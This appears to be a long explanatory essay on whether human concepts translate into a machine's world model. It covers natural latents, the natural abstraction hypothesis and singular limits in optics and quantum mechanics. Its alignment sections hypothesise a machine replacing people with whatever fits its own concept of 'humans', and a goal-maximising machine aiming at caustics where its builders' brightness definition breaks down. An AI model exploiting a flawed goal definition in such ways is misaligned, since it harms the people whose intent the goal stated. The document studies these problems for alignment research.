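A natural latent satisfies both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier post, gives an example. One artist covers a sheet with random green and purple lines, and a second artist copies only the green lines and adds new purple ones. Either picture reveals the green lines. Once someone knows them, the purple lines in one picture don't help predict the other picture, so the green lines are a natural latent.

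Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. X₁ itself is a mediator, though it usually contains a lot of information that can't be recovered from X₂, and a constant is trivially redundant because it accounts for none of the dependence between them. A natural latent contains exactly the information that the observables share, so it is both the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible redundant variable.

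### Why the translation must exist

The core of the theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ is a mediator, Λ′ is redundant, and knowing Λ still leaves two possible values for Λ′, say red and blue. The two observables are independent given Λ, so X₁ could indicate red while X₂ indicates blue. But this is impossible because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree, so Λ must leave only one possible value for Λ′.

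Now suppose Alice's latent is natural. It is therefore redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. This holds for any mediator Bob could have chosen. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information under different labels.

The conditions are also necessary. X₁ is a mediator, because once someone knows X₁, they can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if X₁ determines her latent. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

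In this report, Alice is the human and Bob is the machine. The theorem requires only that the machine's variables mediate, not that they be natural latents. By the necessity half of the theorem, a human concept that isn't a natural latent isn't guaranteed a counterpart in every possible model, but it may still have one in the model that someone actually builds.

### Two batches of coin flips

Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error ε_red is the average uncertainty about a variable that remains after seeing one observable. The mediation error ε_med is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to compare corridors. The uncertainty about a redundant variable Λ′ that remains after learning a mediator Λ is then at most

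H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and computes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start, Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator and ε_med is 0.

The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch usually, but not always, has the same median. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Almost all of this comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is hard to guess only if the bias is that close to one half. This has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then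 close to 1 bit.

The theorem therefore implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. This limit is rather loose, since direct calculation gives roughly 0.041 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and accounting for that lowers the limit to 0.058 bits.

The translation goes only one way here, since knowing that heads were more common does not reveal the bias. The median is also not a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and the median does not explain why. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent if Carol rounds it to the precision that 1,000 flips can support. The bias is nearly redundant if Carol divides the data into large batches, but not if she divides it into single flips, because one flip reveals very little about the bias.

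### Temperature between distant parts of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The observables are the detailed states of two well-separated parts of the gas, and the observer doesn't yet know the temperature. The temperature is redundant because the observer can find it very accurately from any sizeable part of the gas. By the formula in the previous section, the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a cubic millimetre of air typically varies by only about five parts in a billion.

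Mediation holds because collisions scramble the molecules' motions so thoroughly that, once the observer knows the temperature, the details of one part don't help predict a distant part. The parts must be distant because molecules on either side of a shared boundary may have just collided with each other.

The functions f₁ and f₂ don't have to be the same. In a hot oven, X₁ could be the state of the air in one corner and X₂ the state of the radiation in another. An observer would calculate the temperature from molecular speeds in one case and from the energy of the radiation in the other, and get the same answer. A natural latent can therefore be multiply realised, provided something keeps the realisations equal, as the exchange of energy does in the oven. This doesn't seem to help with pain in people and octopuses, because nothing keeps a person's pain equal to an octopus's.

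### Quantities with no natural latent

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observable alone and makes the two observables independent once its value is known.

Two imperfectly correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) quantities fail this test. Suppose the heights of pairs of brothers follow such a distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Every combination of heights is possible, even if some are unlikely, so no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each of the two heights on its own. Even "taller than average" doesn't work, because in a third of pairs one brother is taller than average and the other is shorter. Only a constant is redundant, and a constant would be a mediator only if the heights were unrelated.

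Alice might explain the correlation between two brothers' heights by a hidden family factor, while Bob uses the elder brother's height as the latent. Both latents are mediators, and Alice and Bob make the same predictions. But Bob's latent doesn't determine Alice's. In the simplest model of the family factor, learning the elder brother's height reduces the factor's standard deviation by only about 29%.

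The concepts people use to state their values may often be like this, although Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss the point. A patient's face and words are both unreliable guides to how much pain the patient is in. More data can help, as it did with the coin. If the answers to any two questions on a well-being questionnaire have a correlation of 0.2, the total scores on two sets of 50 questions have a correlation of about 0.93. Whatever the questions have in common is then nearly redundant. But the conditions identify what the observables share, which need not be what anybody values. In this case, it could be a habit of giving cheerful answers.

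### What the guarantee covers

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but a more accurate model must predict some things differently. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by letting the agents disagree about any data outside X₁ and X₂. They advise scientists to look for natural latents over the parts of the world that the current theory predicts correctly, since those latents should carry over to any later theory that explains how the parts interact.

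Newton's concept of mass illustrates the theorem's limits. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of measurements on the same slow body. Newton's theory and relativity predict the same results to within the accuracy of the instruments, and the body's mass is very nearly a natural latent over X₁ and X₂. Relativity must therefore contain something that determines Newtonian mass. Proper mass and relativistic mass both do, so the theorem doesn't settle the choice between them. Its guarantee also covers only the cases the old theory got right, and people need to know how to apply the concept where that theory fails.

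The surviving information may also refer to a different kind of thing. Two samples from one sack of charcoal burn in much the same way. Phlogiston theory explained this by the amount of phlogiston in the charcoal, while oxygen theory explains it with a different variable, the amount of oxygen the charcoal takes up when it burns. That oxygen is not a substance inside the charcoal, so the phlogiston-conserving machine from the first section still could not use this variable.

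Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which two agents make nearly equal predictions but their variables barely translate. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁, and Bob is almost certain that the strings are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is then only about 50 bits, which is small compared with the strings' million bits. But Alice's natural latent is the whole string and Bob's is a constant, so almost nothing translates between them.

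Observing both strings once would show which agent was right. The danger is therefore greatest in situations that neither agent has observed, which a powerful machine is likely to create. A human's model and a machine's model could closely match on everything people have experienced and still have very different latents for what comes next.

A later paper, *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), relaxes the assumptions. It represents world models as transducers, which turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs, and looks for conditions under which models converge even if slightly different training data have given them slightly different interfaces. This is closer to the case of a person and a machine, which have different senses.

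### A translation that nobody can find

The theorem establishes that a translation exists, but not that it is short or that anyone could find it. Suppose both observables contain the same 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, surrounded by unrelated noise. Bob's latent is the number and Alice's is the pair of primes. Both are natural latents and each determines the other, but no published method would let Alice compute the primes from Bob's number in a practical amount of time.

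Even without deliberate concealment, a translation could be impractically long. For example, a machine's latent variable might be the exact state of every particle in a room. That state may well determine whether the people in the room are happy, but, as with supervenience, there might still be no way to work out how.

*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly update on his research with Lorell, lists several related gaps. Natural latents indicate which information a model must pass from one place to another, but reveal much less about how the model will represent it. They may identify the variables in a high-level law, such as pressure and temperature in a gas law, without showing how those variables are related. Wentworth hopes eventually to look through an AI system's internal concepts, choose a suitable one as its goal, and redirect the system's planning towards it. To do this, someone would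 need to recognise the right concept inside the system as well as know that it was there.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates the effort on these problems at one to ten full-time researchers. It also lists *Condensation*, a line of work associated with Sam Eisenstat, among the area's recent outputs.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem describes what follows if a concept is a natural latent. Whether the concepts people care about are natural latents is an empirical question, and Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is an optimistic answer to it. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* breaks the hypothesis into these claims:

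- For most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself.
- The resulting summaries are the high-level concepts that people typically use.
- A wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect natural latents to be widely used. A system that can pass only a little information from one part of its model to another should favour the smallest mediator. A system that must work even when one of its inputs fails should favour variables it can recover from any of the others. They present these as intuitions, and the theorem does not depend on them.

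A gas is the best example of the hypothesis. *The Plan* argues that collisions multiply any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so every detail is soon lost except conserved quantities such as the total energy and the number of molecules. Those quantities and the volume summarise everything that any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, could use for prediction. A rough calculation supports this. In air, each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's direction by about 200, so after about nine collisions, or roughly a billionth of a second, an error of one part in 10²⁰ has grown so large that the direction can't be predicted.

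A critic with a background in physics and philosophy replied in 2026 that the gas is a much messier case than this suggests. The critic cited the choice of coarse-graining, the assumption of a low-entropy early universe and the multiple realisability of temperature, and added that the usual derivations apply only to particles that barely interact. On this view, people construct useful descriptions partly by making choices that physics does not determine, and another observer might choose differently.

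The best reply is that most of these choices don't affect the argument about temperature. As the previous section showed, entropy depends on the coarse-graining much more than temperature does. The assumption about the early universe helps to explain how the gas reached equilibrium, but isn't needed to show that its distant parts share a temperature now. Distant parts of a cup of tea also share a temperature, and its molecules interact strongly. The oven example shows that redundancy doesn't require temperature to have a single microscopic basis. The argument does need the observer's measurements to be imprecise, but every physical observer's measurements are.

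The critic has a stronger case against generalizing from the gas example. Collisions erase almost all the details of a gas's state within a fraction of a second, but no comparable process erases the details of a person's life, so the example doesn't show that "dignity" is a natural latent. The critic also argued that existing AI models may be similar more because they share human training data than because of the structure of the world. Settling that question requires evidence from trained networks.

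### Agents with different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post from 2024, argues that minds converge on the same concepts because the minds are alike. In its example, two systems act on the same grid of black and white pixels and differ only in their goals. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and a central square black. The post predicts that only the first system will develop a concept of "top half".

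A defender of the hypothesis answered that similar goals and senses matter less as agents become more capable. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts once people had instruments to detect them. An agent that does without natural abstractions will either make mistakes or need vastly more computation, for instance to simulate everything at the quantum level. The defender also accepted that if general-purpose agents with different goals did not converge, that would count as evidence against the hypothesis.

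Another commenter suggested putting both systems on the same grid. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, and would learn the other's concepts to do so. This reply seems the most relevant to human values, because a machine that acts among people has to predict what they will do. That gives the machine a reason to learn what people care about, but not to care about the same things.

There may also be too many natural latents. In 2026 Robert Adragna, a research fellow with the agent-theory group Dovetail, asked which of them we should expect an advanced system to learn. All the dogs in a collection share the information that makes them dogs, but the dogs in every subset share something too, and twenty dogs have more than a million subsets. A machine that has learned "person" from examples may have one latent for persons in general and others for persons who resemble the examples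 in various ways. Translating into any of these would meet the theorem's standard, but the differences between them would matter most for people the examples left out.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the boundaries of concepts can change. It accepts that people on different continents independently form concepts for the same stable regularities, but notes that concepts also split, merge and change names as explanations improve. It treats concepts as parts of a record of experience, and counts a division of that record as natural if the parts neither duplicate each other nor add anything the record lacks. On an account like this, a concept that is natural for the experience people have had so far can stop being natural as the record grows, which is one way to describe what happened to honour in Armstrong's example.

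### Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI danger to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that AI systems do not think in human concepts and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis, at least where it matters for safety.

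Wentworth argues that if Yudkowsky were right, people could not reliably give a machine human values or instructions, because the machine could not faithfully represent what the words meant. A machine that aimed to keep humans around would use its own concept of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted that concept but took fewer resources. In that case, Wentworth would consider a 99% probability of catastrophe reasonable. He gave Yudkowsky's position a probability of about 10–20%.

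Whether a human concept can be recovered depends largely on how long its translation into the machine's variables would be. In the simplified version of the argument, a faithful translation would be too long to fit inside the machine. Wentworth thinks that, more realistically, a translation would exist but be so long that people would need very high precision to instil it. The theorem puts no limit on a translation's length, so it cannot settle that dispute.

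Yudkowsky's reply was more qualified than Wentworth's summary. He would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, since electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and much less on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a machine that has nothing like effort might lack the concept "easy to understand" and instead classify problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, heavily reflective.

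A commenter on *The Plan* similarly objected that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less so for a machine with a different architecture. It isn't always clear which concepts are reflective. One participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky listed "marriage", "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that are not reflective. Another answered that a Catholic priest and a divorced couple's friends might disagree about whether the couple had ever been married.

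Another commenter argued that translation is possible. Both human values and predictions of human behaviour depend on what goes on inside people, and treating people as if they were pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. A machine that has to predict people should therefore represent their values fairly explicitly. The theorem gives this some support, although applying it here is an inference. If X₁ is a person's behaviour this month and X₂ is their behaviour next month, what the person finds easy or painful will help to explain both. To the extent that this can be inferred from either month alone, a machine that fully explains the connection between the two months must have the information, even if it never feels effort or pain.

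This argument works best for values that people regularly act on. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that what people pursue often differs from what they claim to value, and that neither gives coherent guidance in circumstances far from ordinary life. People may care most about what they would want after much more thought. Nobody has yet observed what that is, so Alice and Bob could agree on every fact about human behaviour to date and still have no shared data from which to recover it.

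Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably direct a system at any goal its builders choose, even when an adequate and fairly short translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either. He hopes to redirect a trained system's planning instead.

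## Light rays and particle paths as short-wavelength limits

The theorem about Alice and Bob covers only data on which their predictions agree. In optics, physicists can calculate what happens where such agreement ends. Ray optics treats light as lines that bend or bounce at surfaces, and people still use it to design spectacles and telescopes. Wave optics is more accurate, and its equations contain no rays. Ray optics is supposed to be the limit of wave optics as the wavelength λ becomes very small compared with everything the light encounters, and this limit does exist in a sense, but it is singular.

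### Fringes that never settle

Suppose two beams from the same source meet head-on, and each has an intensity of 1 on its own. Ray optics predicts an intensity of 2 wherever they overlap. Waves add differently, because a crest can meet a crest or a trough. Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, uses this as the simplest example of the difficulty. At a distance x along the beams, the intensity is

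I = 4 cos²(2πx/λ)

This rises and falls between 0 and 4, and the bright fringes are half a wavelength apart.

Shortening the wavelength moves the fringes closer together but doesn't make them fainter, so the intensity at a given point keeps oscillating and doesn't approach a limit. At x = 0.1 millimetres, light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres gives an intensity of 4, and shortening the wavelength by 0.6 nanometres gives 0. At a wavelength of 50 nanometres, a change of 0.006 nanometres has the same effect.

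The average intensity over a strip of width w does converge to 2 as the wavelength λ shrinks, since it differs from 2 by at most λ/(πw). For 500-nanometre light and a strip 0.1 millimetres wide, that difference is less than 0.002. In *Singular Limits*, Berry (2002) recalls a critic of Thomas Young's wave theory who objected that two lights shining on a wall ought to cover it with fringes. Young replied that they do, but that a hundred of the fringes would not cover the point of a needle.

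Real lamps blur the fringes further because they emit a range of wavelengths and their waves drift in and out of step. Fringe contrast falls to 0.7% if the phase difference between two waves varies randomly by half a cycle, and to about three parts in a billion if it varies by a whole cycle.

Wave optics recovers the ray formula in a weaker sense than relativity recovers Newton's formula for kinetic energy. Newton's formula is nearly right for every slow body, but the ray formula is wrong at most points of the two-beam pattern, however short the wavelength, and becomes right only after averaging over many points. The averaging comes from the lamps and detectors, and neither the ray formula nor the wave formula for two perfect beams includes it.

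### The bright edge of a rainbow

Even the average is wrong in some places, most famously at the rainbow. Sunlight enters a raindrop, reflects once off the back and leaves at an angle that depends on where it entered. Rays that enter between 0.1 and 0.2 of the drop's radius from its centre line leave at 6 to 11 degrees from the direction opposite the Sun, while those that enter between 0.8 and 0.9 of the radius all leave at 41 to 42 degrees. No ray leaves at an angle much above 42 degrees, so the rays bunch together at this maximum, where we see the bow.

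A caustic is a line or surface where rays bunch in this way. *Common principles behind rainbows and boat wakes* (2025) finds the same mathematics in boat wakes, the shimmering lines on a swimming pool floor and the bright curve inside a cup of tea.

Let C be the distance from the caustic, negative on the bright side. In suitable units, ray optics gives an intensity of 1/√|C| on the bright side and 0 on the dark side. The intensity is therefore infinite at the caustic.

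George Airy worked out the wave theory of the rainbow in the 1830s. For the simplest kind of caustic, a fold, the wave at C is a sum over all the paths that light could take to get there. If s labels the paths and k = 2π/λ, the sum is

ψ = √(k/2π) ∫ exp[ik(s³/3 + Cs)] ds

The expression in round brackets represents the length of path s. Rays are the paths whose length stays the same, to first order, when s changes slightly, so they satisfy s² + C = 0. This equation has two real solutions on the bright side, where two rays cross at each point. The solutions merge at the caustic, and there are none on the dark side.

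Substituting s = t/k^(1/3) turns the integral into a standard function, the Airy function Ai, and the intensity becomes

I = 2π k^(1/3) Ai²(k^(2/3) C)

This intensity is finite everywhere. It fades quickly on the dark side, peaks slightly inside the bright side, and then oscillates in progressively weaker fringes. At the caustic, it is 44% of its peak value. As the wavelength λ shrinks, the peak grows as λ^(−1/3) and the fringes narrow as λ^(2/3).

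| Wavelength | Peak intensity | Width of the fringes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 1/1000 | 10 | 1/100 |
| 0 (ray optics) | infinite | no fringes |

Well inside the bright side, the average of the Airy formula over several fringes is 1/√|C|, the ray result, which doesn't depend on the wavelength. Ray optics therefore fails only in a strip along the caustic. This strip gets narrower as the wavelength shrinks, but more slowly than the wavelength does. When the wavelength is a thousand times shorter, the strip is only a hundred times narrower, so ten times as many wavelengths fit across it.

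In a real rainbow, the extra fringes sometimes appear as supernumerary bows, faint bands just inside the main one. *From Alexander of Aphrodisias to Young and Airy* credits Young with explaining them as interference. Their spacing depends on drop size, which does not affect the ray angles. By Airy's theory, the main band and the first supernumerary in green light are about 1.9 degrees apart for drops 0.1 millimetres in radius, and about 0.4 degrees for drops 1 millimetre in radius. The Sun's disc is half a degree wide, so it blurs the bands from large drops. Physics World's *Deconstructing rainbows* remarks that the name "supernumerary" has survived long after people learned that these bands are an integral part of the rainbow.

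### A theory between the theories

The wave equation implies fringes that ray optics lacks, but the concept of a caustic belongs to ray optics and doesn't appear in the equation. Berry describes these fringes as borderland phenomena, meaning wave effects that take their characteristic form only as the wavelength becomes short and ray optics should apply.

Batterman, in *Theories Between Theories* (1995), draws a stronger conclusion. Fritz Rohrlich had treated ray optics like Newtonian mechanics, and had said that the wavelength disappears from the equations in the limit. Batterman replies that it can't disappear. Away from a caustic, one can approximate the wave by adding a term for each ray that passes through the point:

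ψ ≈ Σ Aⱼ exp(ikφⱼ)

Here Aⱼ depends on how tightly the neighbouring rays are packed, and φⱼ is the length of ray j. Because k is in the exponent, one cannot rewrite this expression as a ray result plus small corrections, as one can with kinetic energy. The approximation fails at a caustic because Aⱼ becomes infinite there.

The remedy comes from René Thom's catastrophe theory, which classifies the caustics that survive small disturbances and gives a standard polynomial for each. The polynomial is s³/3 + Cs for the fold, the simplest caustic, and s⁴/4 + C₂s²/2 + C₁s for the cusp, the next simplest. A slightly squashed raindrop still produces a fold, and therefore the same Airy pattern, perhaps stretched or shifted.

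Batterman observes that these polynomials describe families of rays but have to go inside a wave integral. He therefore considers "catastrophe optics" a third theory, between ray optics and wave optics. He accepts that wave optics can explain why the numbers from ray optics are usually about right. But he thinks "reduction" is the wrong word for the relation, because explaining the rainbow still requires part of ray optics, which wave optics was supposed to replace. He later made a similar argument about freezing and boiling, and Butterfield disputes that argument.

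The history gives Batterman some support. According to Berry, physicists discovered the general patterns by starting from the caustics of ray optics, and only later worked out the full connection with the wave equation. Berry has also written that singular limits often obstruct reduction. But he denies being an antireductionist, and in *Singular Limits* he says that quantum mechanics reduces to classical mechanics despite the singularities. He seems to think the reduction is real but takes more work than setting a parameter to zero.

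### Whether wave optics needs the help

Belot (2003) objects in *Whose Devil?* that the mathematics of ray optics can be defined within the mathematics of wave optics, and that only wave optics needs a physical interpretation. In Belot's thought experiment, a mathematician who knows no physics studies an equation with one very small parameter. She finds certain curves, the envelope where they bunch together, and the Airy integral, and proves that small disturbances leave the pattern intact.

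Someone then tells her that this is the equation for light waves, and explains which quantity is the intensity of light, which conditions represent sunlit drops and which disturbances represent changes in a drop's shape. She has now explained the fringes of the rainbow without hearing about rays. Michael Redhead raised the related objection that physicists often use surplus mathematics without supposing that anything in the world corresponds to it.

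Batterman (2004), in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"*, distinguishes explaining a particular rainbow from explaining why rainbows in general have the same pattern. For a particular rainbow, one could in principle solve the wave equation for the exact drops involved. The general explanation has to show that the drops' exact shapes hardly matter. Batterman argues that this requires describing rays, the lines along which light concentrates as it leaves a drop, and showing that their envelope, called a caustic, keeps its general form when the drop changes. He denies that this makes rays real, because he thinks a good explanation can depend on an idealisation known to be false.

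Both sides accept the derivation, and neither thinks that light consists of rays, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Belot seems right that the derivation needs nothing from outside wave optics. In the Airy integral, the rays are the solutions of s² + C = 0, which anyone could find by asking which paths contribute most. Batterman also seems right that someone who never looked for these solutions could simulate every rainbow correctly without understanding what rainbows have in common.

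A singular limit alone doesn't show that the newer theory leaves something unexplained. Andrew Wayne makes this point in *Emergence and singular limits* (2012) with the van der Pol oscillator, a model of a vibrating system that regulates its own swings. The underlying equation fully explains the oscillator's large-scale behaviour, even though a singular limit connects the two descriptions.

Saatsi's *Realism and Explanatory Perspectives* offers a way to keep both accounts of the rainbow by treating an explanation as information about how one thing depends on another. Ray optics shows how the angle of the bow depends on how strongly water bends light, and wave optics also shows how the fringes depend on the size of the drops.

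Belot's argument is encouraging for ontology identification, a problem none of these philosophers discusses. A machine that models light as waves might have no variable for rays, but people could still define rays using the variables it does have. Rays would also have some explanatory role in its model, which is what Nagel required of anything a bridge law picks out. Batterman's argument is a reason for caution, because the machine might predict well without forming the concept of a ray. People would then have to construct the definition themselves, and they would need to know roughly what they were looking for.

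### From light to matter

Quantum mechanics gives a particle with momentum p a wavelength of h/p, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For an electron at one per cent of the speed of light, the wavelength is about the size of an atom. For a golf ball in flight, it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴ metres. The paths of particles in classical mechanics correspond to light rays. Physicists often say that classical mechanics is the limit of quantum mechanics as h tends to zero. Since h is a constant of nature, this means that h is small compared with some classical quantity in the same units, such as the body's momentum multiplied by the distance it travels.

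Particle paths have caustics too. A ball thrown straight up slows down as it approaches its highest point. The chance of finding it at a given height at a random moment is proportional to 1 divided by its speed, so classical mechanics makes the probability per metre infinite at the top. Quantum mechanics replaces the infinity with an Airy function. The width of the fringes is roughly

(ħ²/2m²g)^(1/3)

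where ħ is h/2π, m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is 6 micrometres for a neutron and 6 × 10⁻²³ metres for a golf ball. The width varies as h^(2/3), just as the width of the rainbow's fringes varies as λ^(2/3).

Batterman argues that the general case parallels optics. One can build an approximate quantum wave from a family of classical paths, but h then appears in the denominator of an exponent, and the construction fails wherever the family has a caustic. Chaotic motion makes this worse because the family keeps folding, which crowds the caustics together until they are too close for the construction to work.

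Chaos also shows that a tiny h is not enough to guarantee classical behaviour. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically, and small differences in its motion grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 days. An isolated quantum system with discrete energy levels can't behave like this for ever, because h limits how fine the details of its motion can become. If N is Hyperion's angular momentum in units of ħ, Berry estimates that the quantum and classical predictions separate after a time

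T ≈ 100 days × ln N

N is about 10⁵⁸, but its logarithm is only about 134, so T is about 37 years. The two theories agree at any fixed time if h is small enough, but for any fixed h they eventually disagree.

The borderland between quantum and classical mechanics also contains patterns that can't be described in classical terms. In classical mechanics, a body's energy can vary continuously, so it has no separate energy levels. In quantum mechanics, the spacing of the high levels depends on whether the corresponding classical motion is regular or chaotic. By the formulas Berry gives, about 9.5% of the gaps between neighbouring levels are less than a tenth of the average gap if the motion is regular, but only 0.8% if it is chaotic. These statistics emerge only near the classical limit, where a small range of energy contains a great many levels.

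### What decoherence adds, and what it leaves open

Astronomers do not expect Hyperion to stop tumbling chaotically after 37 years. That estimate assumes an isolated moon, but the Sun shines on Hyperion. A photon has far too little energy to alter the tumbling noticeably, but according to Berry, a single photon is more than enough to scramble the phases on which the quantum effect depends, and one arrives about every 10⁻³⁰ seconds. Physicists call this loss of interference through contact with the surroundings decoherence. The drifting phases of separate lamps similarly wash out the fringes on Young's wall.

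Rosaler (2015), in *"Formal" vs. "Empirical" Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction*, uses decoherence to explain how a body such as a golf ball comes to follow a Newtonian path:

1. Treat the ball and everything around it as a single quantum system.
2. Contact with air and light quickly suppresses interference between states in which the ball is in noticeably different places. The states that last are narrow wave packets, with a nearly definite position and momentum.
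3. The state of the whole system divides into branches, and the ball has a narrow packet in each.
4. By Ehrenfest's theorem, the average momentum changes at a rate equal to the average force. If the packet is narrow compared with the distances over which the force varies, the average force is nearly the force at the average position. The average position then obeys Newton's second law, to a good approximation.

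Planck's constant keeps its actual value throughout, so a singular limit can't interrupt the argument.

Rosaler calls this a research programme because parts of it are unproven. Physicists have only informal arguments that, for bodies in general, the lasting states are narrow packets. They also have to explain why branching is irreversible in practice when the underlying equation works equally well backwards in time. They must derive the effect of the surroundings from that equation and show, for each kind of system, that the packets spread slowly enough for Newton's laws to hold for as long as they do in practice. Wojciech Zurek has argued that decoherence also removes the difficulty about chaos, but Rosaler reports no consensus on this.

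Decoherence explains why the branches stop interfering with each other, but not why an observer finds only one outcome, so it does not solve the measurement problem either. The rival interpretations of quantum mechanics explain the single outcome in different ways, and Rosaler's account depends on one of them being right.

Franklin (2026), in *Against Rigour*, nevertheless considers decoherence a better explanation of classical behaviour than any limit in h. Molecules heavier than 25,000 hydrogen atoms have shown interference in experiments, so large objects do not always behave classically. An object's contact with its surroundings also matters, and one has to work out its effect case by case.

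### Formal and empirical reduction

Rosaler thinks the dispute about singular limits confuses two kinds of reduction. Formal reduction holds if the old theory's mathematics is a special or limiting case of the new theory's. Mathematicians could settle this without experiments. Empirical reduction holds if the new theory can model, at least as accurately, every real system that the old theory modelled well. This depends on the world as well as the two theories, because only observation can establish where the old theory worked and how well.

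Rosaler makes the empirical test precise for a moving body. Suppose Newton's laws predict its position to within δ for a time τ. The quantum model must be at least as accurate, so the two predicted paths can differ by at most 2δ. The reduction succeeds if they stay that close throughout τ with a probability very near 1.

A singular limit can block formal reduction but not empirical reduction. It concerns what happens as λ or h tends to zero, but real light has a nonzero wavelength, and h has a fixed value. Empirical reduction requires agreement only at the actual values, and only to the accuracy that the old theory achieved. Ray optics successfully predicted the brightness of visible patches of a wall, and wave optics gives the same brightness for those patches. Wave optics doesn't have to reproduce the infinite intensity that ray optics predicts at a caustic, because that prediction was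 never correct.

Rosaler doubts that singular limits settle even the formal question. A limit is defined for a mathematical function, and a theory is not a function. Some quantities have singular limits as h tends to zero, while others have regular ones. Neither Berry nor Batterman has explained which quantities determine whether a whole theory reduces.

Franklin reports that Benjamin Feintzeig defends formal reduction. In 2022 work, Feintzeig describes the quantities of quantum and classical theory by their algebra, the rules for combining them, and shows that the quantum rules change continuously into the classical ones as h tends to zero. Feintzeig also argues that anyone who believes successful theories describe reality needs more than agreement about observations. Franklin answers that such a limit cannot show which real systems will behave classically. Both points seem sound. Feintzeig's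 result resembles the change of variable that made the quadratic equation regular, since it shows that the two theories share more structure than the waves alone suggest. We still need decoherence to determine where that structure applies.

### A goal stated in terms of rays

The cited works cover only physics, so applying them to goals is again an inference. Suppose a machine has to arrange mirrors to make the brightest point on a target as bright as possible, and its builders defined brightness as the density of rays. Under ray optics, every arrangement that puts a caustic on the target scores infinity, so the machine cannot use the goal to choose between them. If the machine then adopts wave optics, its new model has a finite intensity at every point but no rays, and somebody has to rebind "density of rays" to something in the new model.

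Over most of the target, the density of rays translates easily into the wave intensity averaged over a small patch, and the size of the patch hardly matters. At a caustic it matters a great deal. For a patch that extends a distance w inwards from the caustic, ray optics gives an average intensity of 2/√w, and wave optics agrees as long as the patch contains many fringes. If the patch is narrower than a single fringe, nothing in the wave model corresponds to the density of rays. The wave still has an intensity there, but it depends on the wavelength, which was not part of the original goal. As with the goal about mass, the right successor depends on what the owner wants. Someone who wanted to heat a pan would average over the whole pan, while someone who wanted to expose photographic film would average over a single grain.

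So a concept can be recoverable everywhere people have used it successfully and still have no counterpart at the edge of that domain. If a machine's model reproduced every clear case of consent, "consent" would pass something like Rosaler's empirical test, but it might still have no definite application to a case unlike all of those. The test would also be harder to run than it is in optics, because physicists can measure where ray optics worked, but people would have to judge which past uses of "consent" were successful, and they might disagree.

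The failure of ray optics is easy to notice because it predicts an infinite intensity, which is obviously wrong. The Airy formula also gives the width of the strip where ray optics is unreliable. A moral concept, by contrast, might give a wrong verdict that looks ordinary at the edge of its domain.

The unreliable region matters even if it is small. The strip along a caustic covers very little of the target but contains its brightest points, so a machine told to maximise brightness will aim for the places where its builders' definition of brightness fails.

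## Freezing and boiling in finite bodies

Batterman's argument about caustics has a counterpart in the physics of freezing and boiling, where the parameter taken to a limit is the number of molecules, N. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work in bulk matter, represents a phase transition such as boiling as a singularity, a point where some quantity jumps or becomes infinite. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from its molecules, does the same. But its equations for a finite number of molecules have no singularities, and a litre of water can boil even though it contains a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵.

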